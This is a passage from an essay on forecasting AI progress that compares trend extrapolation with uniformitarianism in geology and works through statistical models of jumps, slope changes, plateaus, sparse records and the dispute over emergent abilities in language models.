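
$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = 10d$$

so with a first doubling of seven months, the horizon would become infinite within 70 months, and it would do so without a jump. The same group's AI Futures Model (December 2025) extends the horizon trend until AI can automate coding, then adds the effect of AI that is increasingly good at choosing experiments. It put full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier forecast had, mainly because the group now expected partly automated research to bring smaller speed-ups. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by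 one of its own researchers, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research. The revision changed how fast progress goes at each stage and left it continuous.

### Surveys and personal judgement

Surveys ask researchers when AI will reach a milestone, but not how it will get there. The median date given for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. A researcher who expects steady progress until 2047 would give the same answer as one who expects a single breakthrough that year. The surveys therefore allow for sudden jumps, but the dates don't show whether anyone expects one.

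Since 2016, most respondents to the same surveys have seen at least a roughly even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that milestone. Those researchers do not expect progress to continue at a constant rate, at least beyond human level.

Personal forecasts such as Cotra's give people the same freedom. The forecasting website Metaculus combines many such judgements. Its median date for artificial general intelligence, under a fairly undemanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters evidently change their dates readily, but they may get the new dates by making the same curve steeper.

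### Are AI forecasters uniformitarians?

In the table, "yes" under one of the four uniformities means that the method assumes it.

| Method | Law: one equation throughout | Process: known sources of progress | Rate: constant speed | State: no lasting change in conditions | Can a jump occur inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a logarithmic chart | Yes | Yes, without naming them | Yes | Yes | No |
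| ECI trend with a change of slope | Yes, on each side of the break | Yes, without naming them | Only between breaks | Yes | No |
| S-curves for two techniques | Yes | Yes | No, growth slows | No, techniques mature | Only when reasoning first appears |
| Scaling law | Yes | Yes, for one training method | Per doubling of computation, not per year | Yes | On the calendar, if computation leaps |
| Cotra, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No, each input has its own curve | Yes | No |
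| Davidson, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No, AI takes over research | No |
| *AI 2027* and AI Futures Model | Yes | Yes | No | No, AI takes over research | No |
| Surveys and personal forecasts | Up to the forecaster | Up to the forecaster | Up to the forecaster | Up to the forecaster | Yes, if the forecaster expects one |

A forecaster who extends a straight line comes close to following Lyell's full rule. The match is imperfect because a constant doubling time makes the gain in hours grow every year, whereas Lyell held that causes never became stronger. The charge fits Davidson and the AI Futures group much less well, since both expect the near future to be radically different from the present. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does not assume constant rates either, but its conclusion is less certain, because simulations based on recent trends produced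 self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases.

These modellers resemble Kelvin more than Lyell. Kelvin kept the laws of physics and the known processes but rejected constant rates and the steady state, and he drew a smooth cooling curve. Davidson's model has the same structure, except that activity rises instead of falling. A smooth model of AI progress could also fail as Kelvin's did, by leaving out a process that changes the speed, even if there is no jump.

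Process is also what AI researchers disagree about most. Some expect that more computation and incremental improvements to current methods will be enough for human-level AI. Others, such as Yann LeCun, argue that today's language models lack something essential that a different design will have to supply. These sceptics deny uniformity of process and mostly expect slower progress as a result, which reverses the position in geology. Cuvier turned to unknown causes because the known ones seemed too weak to explain what had already happened, whereas LeCun thinks current methods are too weak to produce what other people predict.

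Outsiders often cannot see which processes are driving a trend. EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that METR estimated progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A forecaster outside the company can use the new rate of progress but has little evidence for judging how long it will last.

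### What the reviews criticise

Sarma and colleagues state the main objection: "Trend extrapolation assumes continuity; it cannot predict discontinuities". They count plateaus as well as breakthroughs as discontinuities, so their objection also covers changes in slope. They recommend monitoring that can detect a break as it happens, and suggest that scenarios and even science fiction may help people think about changes that don't appear in any trend. But they list continuity as a weakness of extrapolation only. They criticize Cotra's and Davidson's models for uncertain parameters and a lack of independent testing, although those models exclude jumps just as firmly.

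Costa is more worried about how AI progress is measured. Measuring a trend requires the same instrument throughout, and AI benchmarks keep changing. Across seven models that METR scored on both the original and revised versions of its time-horizon tests, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). Joining the two series without adjustment could therefore produce a change in slope caused by the switch in tests. METR warned that it could not directly compare growth rates on the two versions over the whole period, because it had not re-estimated the models from before 2023. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

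METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements in Costa's audit. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so a flaw in either could affect most of the record at once. Costa concludes that a forecast that gives a date can be defensible if the forecaster treats it as a claim about a particular version of a test.

### Why forecasters use trends anyway

Lyell's complaint about invented catastrophes also applies to AI forecasting. A forecaster who may invent any breakthrough can justify any date, including the one she hopes for or fears. She loses most of that freedom if she fits a trend line, because she then has a number for a particular month, and anyone can check how far off it was when the month arrives. Cotra could tell within weeks that her forecast was too low because she had written down her percentiles.

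People who expect an abrupt break also use trends. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an article on the companion site to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, grants that extending a long-steady line by another year or two often works reasonably well. But it objects that nobody knows which points on the line correspond to which events in the world. A forecaster could correctly predict the score for 2027 without knowing what an AI with that score will do.

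Ignoring the trend can also assume more continuity than extending it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, urge research institutions to plan for AI that keeps improving, while admitting that the trend could stop. They point out that a curriculum or safeguard designed around today's models will take effect only after newer models have replaced them. An institution that designs for today's models is in effect forecasting no progress, which is a worse forecast than a straight-line extension of the trend.

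The DeepMind researchers give a practical reason for assuming continuity. If capabilities rise roughly smoothly, a company can prepare for the abilities it expects in the next model and test its safeguards as it goes. If any ability could appear at any time, the company would have to prepare for all of them, which the researchers consider economically infeasible. This is a good reason to want continuity and a reasonable basis for dividing up effort, but it isn't evidence that progress is continuous. The researchers argue for that separately, using the record of past technologies and of AI itself.

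### How far the comparison with geology goes

People who argue about takeoff sometimes use the geologists' labels, calling those who expect smooth progress gradualists and those who expect a sharp transition catastrophists. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* takes its title from a theory in palaeontology, which Gould helped develop, that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) apply the same theory to electronic components in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*. None of this examines AI forecasters' assumptions as Rudwick and Gould examined Lyell's.

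The closest work to an examination of continuity assumptions in AI forecasts is about life on other planets. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) finds a "hidden uniformitarianism" in an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter, which implies that life very rarely appears on planets like the Earth. The paper describes a galaxy where the risk of extinction is usually very low but has short, sharp spikes. It argues that accepting this picture means giving up uniformity of rate, which it calls a cherished prejudice of the nineteenth century and most of the twentieth. The suspicion is that AI forecasters hold a similar prejudice.

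Nobody seems to have compared AI forecasting with geology at length, so the analogy remains untested. Its obvious weakness is that Lyell and his critics disagreed about past events, and later geologists could look for the boulders and craters that a large enough catastrophe leaves. AI forecasters disagree about future events, so they can't look for traces of a 2028 jump in 2026 data.

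## What a trend model does before and after a jump

AI forecasters can work out the probability their own models give to a future jump and how quickly those models would adjust after one. Both depend less on the trend line than on what the forecaster assumes about departures from it.

### A fixed line with normal errors

The simplest assumption is that each new AI model lands at random around a fixed line. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, where one unit is one doubling, the score of a model released at time $t$ is

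$$y_t = a + bt + e_t$$

Here $a$ is the starting level, $b$ the slope and $e_t$ the error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, so about two-thirds of models fall within $\sigma$ of the line.

Suppose past models have scattered around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and the next one lands three doublings above it, at eight times the expected value. Under a normal distribution, a result at least six standard deviations above the line has a probability of about one in a billion, so with a new model every week it would happen roughly once in 20 million years.

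The one-in-a-billion estimate isn't credible, because data on thirty past models can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-thousand event. The estimate comes from the bell curve, whose tail thins out extremely fast. The forecaster probably chose that curve because it is convenient and fits the middle of the data well.

### Errors that accumulate

A fixed line also implies that every departure is temporary. However far above the line one model lands, the forecast for the next is back on it. In a *random walk with drift*, departures last:

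$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each score equals the previous score plus a steady drift $\mu$ and a random shock $n_t$. The forecast is the latest score plus the average past step multiplied by the number of steps ahead. That average depends only on the first and last scores in the record, because the scores between them cancel out.

A forecast $\tau$ steps ahead can go wrong in two ways. Let $\sigma$ now be the standard deviation of one shock. The $\tau$ shocks still to come add up to a variance of $\sigma^2\tau$. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only $m$ past steps, which gives the estimate a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and using it $\tau$ times turns that into $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. The expected squared error is the sum:

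$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. At each past date, they used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be mainly because changes in neighbouring years resembled each other, so shocks built up faster than independent ones would. Once they corrected for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well.

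This is a serious success for trend forecasting, and it shows how wide a calibrated forecast's range has to be. In the invented example, with shocks of 0.5 doublings and 20 past steps, the standard deviation ten steps ahead is 1.9 doublings, so a score at least three doublings above the forecast has a 6% chance. At the very next step, the chance of the same excess is about one in 400 million. A random walk with normal shocks can move far from its old path, but only through many small steps.

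### Making room for a jump

A forecaster can remove part of the overconfidence by treating $\sigma$ as an estimate too. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors, measured against the estimated noise, then follow *Student's t-distribution*, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom, here $m-1$, fall. Even if the underlying shocks are normal, a result six times the expected error has a chance of about 1 in 500 with five past changes and 1 in 80,000 with sixteen.

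A forecaster can also assume heavy tails from the start, or model jumps directly. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of including a jump, and jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two doublings, so small jumps are more common than large ones. The chance that a jump is at least three doublings is $e^{-3/2}$, or about 22%, so the chance that a given release includes a jump that large is about 0.45%.

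| Assumption | Chance that the next model lands at least three doublings too high |
|---|---|
| Fixed line, normal errors of 0.5 doublings | 1 in 1 billion |
| Random walk, normal shocks of 0.5 doublings, 20 past steps | 1 in 400 million |
| Normal shocks, noise estimated from 5 past steps, result six times the expected error | 1 in 500 |
| Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom, scale of 0.5 doublings | 1 in 200 |
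| 2% chance of a jump averaging two doublings | 1 in 200 |

All five assumptions could come with the same doubling time, yet the probabilities differ by a factor of millions.

The *logarithmic score* measures how much that difference matters. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so zero is perfect and lower is worse. Suppose two forecasters each give a probability that the next model will land at least three doublings above the line. If it doesn't, the one who assumes normal errors loses practically nothing, and the one who allows for jumps loses 0.0045. If it does, they score about −20.7 and −5.4. Allowing for jumps therefore gains about 15 points when one happens, which is as much as it loses over about 3,400 releases without such a jump.

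The penalty for allowing for jumps is larger when forecasts are scored on the exact result instead of a yes-or-no question. The jump model has moved 2% of its probability away from the trend, which worsens its score by up to 0.02 per quiet release and improves it by about 12 when a leap of three doublings comes. The allowance therefore breaks even if such a leap comes roughly once in 600 releases. Under either scoring method, the penalty is small compared with the gain when a jump comes. But the 2% is an invented number, and a forecaster would have to base a real one on evidence such as the historical rate of jumps in other technologies.

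Farmer and Lafond give some reason to think insurance against jumps is unnecessary. Some of the technologies they studied had clear breaks, but these were "not so large and so common" as to ruin the forecasts, and the forecast errors gave little evidence of heavy tails. However, many of their figures are averages over a whole year, which spreads a sudden drop in cost across two entries. Heavy-tailed shocks also mostly affect short-range forecasts, because over many steps the shocks average out. A forecast about the next AI model covers a single step, where the evidence from yearly costs is weakest.

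### One outlier, two explanations

Suppose the model three doublings above the line has arrived. The leap could be real, or the test could have gone wrong. A forecaster who uses normal distributions for both real variation and measurement error splits the gap between them in proportion to their variances. For example, the scatter of 0.5 doublings might combine measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.4 and real variation with a standard deviation of 0.3, since their variances, 0.16 and 0.09, add up to 0.25. The real share is 0.09/0.25, or 36%, so she accepts about 1.1 of the three doublings as real and attributes the other 1.9 to error.

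This share is the same for a surprise of any size, which is strange when the surprise is too large for either source to plausibly produce. The share also rises slowly as more models arrive. Suppose the real part is a lasting change, and the next model also lands three doublings above the old line. Averaging the two measurements halves the error variance to 0.08, so the real share becomes 0.09/0.17, or 53%. Reaching 90% would take sixteen models in a row at the same height. A forecaster who has seen the jump and reasons correctly from these assumptions will therefore still discount part of it for a long time.

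A forecaster who allows for rare large events learns much faster. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of a real jump and a 2% chance of a serious testing fault, and that the two have the same range of sizes. After one outlier, the two explanations are equally likely. If the next model scores at the same level, the odds that the jump was real rise to more than 100 to 1, because if the first score was a fault, a second rare event would be needed to explain the next one. If the next model returns to the old trend, the odds in favour of a fault are thousands to one.

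The calculation assumes that faults occur independently across models. If both models took the same flawed test, the second result adds much less evidence, and a result from a different test would add more.

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, prove a more general result. They distinguish four types of change: an outlier that affects only one observation, a permanent shift in level, a change that fades over time, and a shock that spreads through the series as ordinary shocks do. At the last observation in a series, the estimated effect is identical for all four, so a forecaster cannot tell from the data which one occurred. She still has to choose, and her next forecast will be three doublings too high if she starts from the latest value and it was a fault, or three doublings too low if she stays on the old line and the jump was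 real.

A companion article, *Forecasting time series with outliers* (Chen and Liu, 1993), suggests that this may justify using human judgement alongside the statistics. That seems right for AI, where a forecaster often knows things that are missing from the series of scores, such as whether the developer announced a new training method or the testers found a bug.

### What economists learned from failed forecasts

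Economists have faced this problem many times. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine possible sources of forecast error, including wrong equations, badly estimated coefficients, faulty data and larger random shocks. They conclude that shifts in intercepts and linear trends harm forecasts most and are the main cause of "forecast failure", their term for forecasts that are significantly worse than the model's past performance had led people to expect. In a chart of AI progress, a shift in the intercept is a jump and a shift in the trend is a slope change. The website Economics Observatory calls an unexpected change in the average value of the data a "location shift".

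A model that fits past data closely can still forecast badly. Hendry and Doornik (1997), in *The Implications for Econometric Modelling of Forecast Failure*, argue that whether a forecast fails depends entirely on events after it was made, and that nobody can determine this from the earlier data. Six years of close fit to a straight line are therefore evidence about the next year of AI progress only if the causes of breaks have stayed the same.

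Hendry and his colleagues also explain why some models go on failing after a shift. Many economic models include an equilibrium, a normal relationship to which the economy is supposed to return. If the equilibrium itself moves up, the model keeps forecasting a fall back to the old one. A fixed trend line has the same defect. After a real jump of three doublings, a forecaster using one keeps predicting that the next AI model will be much worse than the last.

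Forecasting changes instead of levels avoids most of this. If the average of a series moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, forecasts based on the old level stay wrong, but the change from one period to the next is unusual only once, by $\mu_2 - \mu_1$. A forecaster who starts from the latest value therefore misses the jump and then recovers. But she also carries the latest measurement error into each forecast, which makes her less accurate when there is no jump. If all the scatter is measurement error, her typical miss is 0.7 doublings, compared with 0.5 for the fixed line.

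Hendry and Clements use this to explain why crude methods often beat elaborate economic models in forecasting competitions. They argue that the crude methods won because they adapted quickly, rather than because they were simple, which is the usual explanation. A straight line in time is also very simple, and it does badly after a shift. Economists can get some of the same benefit with an *intercept correction*, which moves a model's forecasts up or down to offset its latest errors. This works if the shift was real, though critics have called it a cheat.

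None of these remedies helps before a jump. A break that comes after the forecast damages the forecasts of adaptive and rigid methods alike. Adapting quickly can help a forecaster accept a jump sooner once it has happened, but it doesn't correct an earlier forecast that gave the jump a one-in-a-billion chance.

### When the pace changes

A slope change is harder to see because no single model looks out of place. Suppose a measure has doubled every seven months for 60 months, and the doubling time then drops to four months. For simplicity, assume that models are released at even intervals and the data have no noise. Twelve months after the change, a line fitted to all 72 months gives a doubling time of 6.6 months.

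The reason is that the new trend covers only a small part of the record. If $f$ is the fraction of the record that comes after the change, the fitted slope has moved from the old slope towards the new one by

$$3f^2 - 2f^3$$

With $f = 1/6$, that is 7%. The fitted doubling time is still 6.1 months after two years and 5.1 months after five. A longer steady history slows the correction, so a forecaster with excellent records would take longer to notice the change than one with poor records.

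The forecasts are further off than the doubling time suggests. If the forecaster extends her line from month 72 to month 84, her forecast will be about 2.1 doublings too low, a factor of more than four. Starting from the latest score and adding the average past growth reduces the error to about 1.1 doublings, because at least the starting point is right. Using only the last twelve months would give the exact answer, but only because the example has no noise.

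With the scatter of 0.5 doublings restored and one model a month, a line through the twelve months since the change will typically give a doubling time between three and six months, which is enough to show that something has happened. A six-month window is much less reliable. Even if the old trend had continued unchanged, nearly one six-month window in five would show a doubling time of four months or less, so a forecaster who relied on such windows would regularly announce false accelerations.

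### False alarms and delay

*Change-point models* estimate the date of a break instead of fixing a window in advance. In the simplest version, two lines meet at an unknown date. A computer tries every possible date, fits a slope on each side, and keeps the date with the smallest errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the forecaster needs a rule for how much better the fit must be before she accepts the break.

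Any such rule trades false alarms against delay. In the example, the new trend rises above the old one by about 0.11 doublings a month. If the forecaster raises the alarm whenever a model lands at least one doubling above the old line, the new trend takes about nine months to reach that threshold, and chance sets off a false alarm about every 44 months when the trend hasn't changed. Raising the threshold to one and a half doublings lengthens the average time between false alarms to 62 years, but the new trend then takes 14 months to reach it. Combining several models can reduce both false alarms and delay, but the trade-off remains.

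Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Monthly tests on a growing series share most of their data, so the real figure is lower. Still, Hendry and Clements point out that the chance of a false alarm approaches certainty as the tests go on. Statisticians have designed sequential tests that control the overall false-alarm rate, but Hendry and Clements expect these to be weak at finding real breaks.

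Ho and colleagues measured this trade-off for AI. Their promising result, detecting a doubling of the pace within two to three months, came from simulated histories in which they knew the true trend. Capability rose steadily at first, then two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each simulated model a random quarter of the available benchmarks, estimated its capability from the scores alone, and fitted two lines. They counted the acceleration as detected if the later line was steeper than the earlier one by a large enough ratio.

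Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

Their method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration at all, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. After an alarm, the probability is

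$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.38} \approx 0.23$$

So more than three in four alarms would be false. An alarm would still more than double her original 10%, which makes it worth investigating, as Ho and colleagues recommend. They call the method ad hoc and expect better sequential tests to help.

On real data, the method estimated the April 2024 speed-up, which is also visible in the ECI trend, at a factor of 1.95. This fell just short of the factor of two required for a detection. A forecaster should not treat 1.95 and 2.0 as opposite findings, and can avoid doing so by reporting the probability of a break instead of a yes or no. A more gradual acceleration, which Ho and colleagues consider possible, would probably take longer to detect.

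### Does a flexible model just fit noise?

Much of this helps the case for a straight line. Scatter looks like acceleration in short windows, change-point models find breaks that aren't there, and a forecaster who is free to add a jump wherever the line fails can fit any history perfectly. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecasts improved steadily as they used more past years, up to sixteen, the most that enough of their series allowed. This is what a constant underlying pace would produce, and it is good evidence against discarding old data after every surprise.

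But the forecaster can allow for jumps without a short memory, by keeping the long-run line as her central forecast and moving 2% of her probability into a tail. Between jumps, her central forecast would be almost the same as everyone else's. She risks fitting noise if she chooses the rate and size of jumps after seeing the data. She can avoid this by writing both numbers down beforehand, as Cotra did with her percentiles, and using the log score, which will be worse if she allowed too much for jumps.

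Choosing those numbers is the weak point of the jump model. A run of thirty AI models without a jump is compatible with a jump rate of zero, but also with a rate of 2% per release, which would produce such a run 55% of the time. The AI record alone therefore justifies neither including the tail nor assigning a probability of one in a billion.

### Plateaus

Smooth priors are just as bad at allowing for a sudden stop. If a measure has been doubling every seven months and the best score then doesn't improve for 21 months, it ends up three doublings below the trend line. A fixed line with normal errors of 0.5 doublings gives a score that low the same one-in-a-billion chance as the leap, but stalls of nearly two years are far more common than that in the history of technology.

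Farmer and Lafond saw signs of this asymmetry in their tests. At long range, progress tended to be slightly slower than they had forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Their sample may also understate the problem. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to drop. Their forecast did allow for a reversal in solar panel prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year for more than three decades. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

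The jump model in the example does no better than the straight line here, because all its jumps go up. It also adds 0.04 doublings to the average forecast at every release (2% of two doublings), so a forecaster who adopts it without allowing for stalls makes her forecast more optimistic as well as less certain.

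## How incomplete records and chosen measures hide or create jumps

Even a forecaster who allows for jumps can only recognise them in scores that other people chose to collect, on a scale those people chose. Geologists also depend on incomplete records, and in the early 1980s they described two ways such records distort the apparent speed of change.

### Sudden extinctions that look gradual

Lyell argued that gaps in the rock record make slow changes look sudden. In 1982 the palaeontologists Philip Signor and Jere Lipps showed that gaps can also make a sudden change look slow. The last known fossil of a species almost never comes from its last survivor, and the rarer the species, the more time tends to separate that fossil from the extinction.

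Suppose four species of shellfish die out on the same day. A collector searches the cliff metre by metre below the layer laid down that day, with a fixed chance $p$ of finding a given species in any one metre. On average, there will be $(1-p)/p$ empty metres above each species' highest fossil.

| Chance of a find in each metre | Average empty rock above the last find | Chance of finding nothing in the top three metres |
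|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 metres | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 metre | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 metres | 73% |
| 5% | 19 metres | 86% |

Her chart will show the species disappearing one after another over nearly 20 metres. If each metre took 20,000 years to form, deaths that all happened on a single day will seem to have been spread over almost 400,000 years.

Palaeontologists argued about this after geologists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. *The Day the Mesozoic Died* recounts that the highest dinosaur bone then known lay three metres below the boundary marking the end of the Cretaceous, so some suggested that the dinosaurs had died out before the asteroid struck. Others replied that dinosaur bones are too scarce to expect one right at the boundary. The table supports this reply, since a fossil that turns up in one metre out of ten will be missing from the top three metres 73% of the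 time.

The amount of rock available to search also affects how many fossils are found. Weinreb's *Catastrophic Events in the History of Life* (2002) explains that the number of known genera of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid, with coiled shells) drops sharply towards the end of the Cretaceous, but so does the area of sedimentary rock where they could be found. Signor and Lipps showed that the two rise and fall together throughout the age of the dinosaurs. Later research, described in the University of Bristol's *Ammonites’ fate sealed by meteor strike that wiped out dinosaurs*, concluded that ammonites were not in decline before they died out.

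More collecting can help distinguish a sudden extinction from a gradual one. If a collector has a 10% chance of finding a species in each metre of rock, searching every metre twice raises that chance to 19%. The average gap between the species' last known fossil and the level where it died out then shrinks from 9 metres to about 4. But if a species died out lower down, more searching won't turn up fossils of it above that level.

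This is roughly what happened on the Bay of Biscay. At Zumaya in northern Spain, earlier collectors had found no ammonites in the last several metres of the Cretaceous. Ward (1988), in *Maastrichtian Ammonite and Inoceramid Ranges from Bay of Biscay Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary Sections*, reported that new collecting there and at neighbouring cliffs had found ammonites within the last metre at every site. Inoceramids, a group of clams, still disappeared much lower down at all of them, except for one small genus that reached the boundary. So the ammonites' apparent early disappearance resulted from poor sampling, while most of the clams probably did die out earlier.

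The palaeontologist Norman MacLeod drew a more pessimistic lesson from Signor and Lipps in a 1995 mailing-list post, *K/T, Sig-Lipps (or is it Signor-Lip?)*. He argued that first and last fossils cannot settle whether an extinction was abrupt, because the record is always biased towards a gradual pattern. This is a good reason not to treat a gradual pattern as proof of a sudden event. But the contrast between ammonites and clams shows that first and last fossils become more informative when collectors search several groups thoroughly in the same rocks.

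AI testers can make the same mistake when dating the start of an ability rather than the end of a species. Suppose a new training method improves ten abilities at once, but testers check three of them every month and the other seven only once a year, at different times. They will record the gains over the following year, so a sudden general improvement will look like steady progress. Anyone who still has access to an old model can fill the gaps later by giving it the missing tests.

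### Rates that depend on the time span

Geologists calculate how fast sediment built up by dividing the thickness between two dated layers by the difference in their ages (*Sediment accumulation rates and high resolution age depth models*). In 1981 Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 such rates. According to his abstract, quoted in *Sediment accumulation rates and bias* (2007), the rates varied by at least 11 orders of magnitude, and the average rate fell steadily as the time span between the dated layers grew.

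A river might leave 10 centimetres of mud in one day's flood and nothing for the rest of the century. A geologist who measured only the day of the flood would correctly calculate a rate of 36.5 metres a year, and one who measured the whole century would, also correctly, get one millimetre a year.

In real records, the measured rate keeps falling as the time span grows, whereas it would level off at one millimetre a year if the flood came exactly once a century. Schumer and Jerolmack (2009), in *Real and Apparent Changes in Sediment Deposition Rates Through Time*, explain this by assuming that the gaps have no typical length, so the longest gap usually grows with the span. The measured rate then falls as $t^{\gamma-1}$, where $t$ is the time span and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how common very long gaps are. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a span 100 times as long gives a rate one-tenth as high.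 A geologist who compares the past century with a million-year average will therefore conclude that deposition has sped up even if it hasn't.

AI forecasters risk the same error when they compare the latest few months with a six-year average. The two and a half months behind Cotra's surprise had a doubling time of two months. If no better model had appeared for another five months, the doubling time over the full seven and a half months would have been about six months, close to METR's long-run figure. A fairer comparison would be with the fastest two-and-a-half-month stretches in earlier years.

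### Infrequent releases and broad averages

Suppose a company's best internal model doubles its score every six months, but the company releases a model only once a year. The public sees the score stay flat for a year and then suddenly quadruple. AI Impacts' method for measuring discontinuities correctly gives a discontinuity of zero here, because two doublings are a year's worth of progress and a year has passed. But outsiders would see the same chart if the internal score had stayed flat for eleven months and quadrupled in the twelfth. Infrequent releases can therefore make steady progress look abrupt, and can also hide a real jump between two points that lie on the trend.

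Averages also hide jumps on individual tests. If a model's score on one of 40 tests leaps from 10% to 90%, a plain average of all 40 rises by only two points. If AI went from 0% to 100% on one more of those tests every month, the average would climb in a straight line, by 2.5 points a month, even though each test's score jumped all at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more complicated than a plain average, and few models take all its tests, but a leap on one test has a similarly limited effect on the score of a model that has taken many. A leap on every test at once would show up clearly in both measures.

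METR's time horizon also averages over tasks that an AI usually either can or cannot do. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if an AI's repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. The smooth curve relating success to task length comes only from pooling many tasks.

### Steep middles and full marks

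A score that can only range from 0% to 100% has to flatten at both ends. On a typical S-shaped curve, equal improvements in ability produce scores of 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains are 23 points each in the middle and 7 at the ends. Steady improvement therefore looks like a slow start, a breakthrough and a slowdown.

Near the top of the scale, the flattening hides real jumps. A model that starts at 27% and improves by three of those steps at once reaches 88%. The same improvement from 95% adds less than five points, and it may add nothing if the answer key is wrong on a few questions. Such a test can't reveal a stall either. A forecaster who sees scores stuck at 95% can conclude that the test is too easy, but can infer almost nothing about the pace of progress.

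### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about jumps and scoring began with language models that seemed to acquire abilities suddenly as they grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Wei and colleagues found dozens of similar cases across several model families.

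Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all ten digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the rest, it scores the point with probability $p^{10}$.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
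|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand one stays near zero and then shoots up. On a logarithmic chart, the right-hand column's growth appears to slow instead, because each step from 50% to 90% of digits right multiplies the score by less than the one before (6.2, then 4.7, 3.8 and 3.2).

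Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, and the sharp rise became smooth. Second, in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Third, they produced sudden "emergence" in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

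They also showed that the small models' true accuracy was above zero. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test. When successes are this rare, a small test can make gradual improvement look sudden. This is the opposite of the Signor–Lipps effect, in which a sparse fossil record makes a sudden extinction look gradual.

This is strong evidence that the scoring created many of the reported jumps, though it doesn't show that all of them arose this way. Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem of all-or-nothing scoring in their paper, and noted that some of their examples were multiple-choice questions, which don't require getting a long chain of steps right. Finding a smooth measure after a jump is also much easier than naming one beforehand.

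Some apparent jumps remain when the scoring changes. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on the same data and compared each model's test scores with its error in predicting text. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, the models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain value, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. The scoring rule is therefore unlikely to explain those cases, although the upturn is a change of slope and need not be a jump.

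Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) found another source of sudden change when they trained small networks on artificial tasks many times, each time from different random starting values. Networks of a given size tended to fall into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. As networks got larger, the share in each group changed gradually, but someone who trained just one network of each size could see a sharp leap. A company usually trains only one model of its largest size, so such a jump would be real for its customers even if the average over a hundred training runs moved smoothly.

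### From 3 minutes to 30

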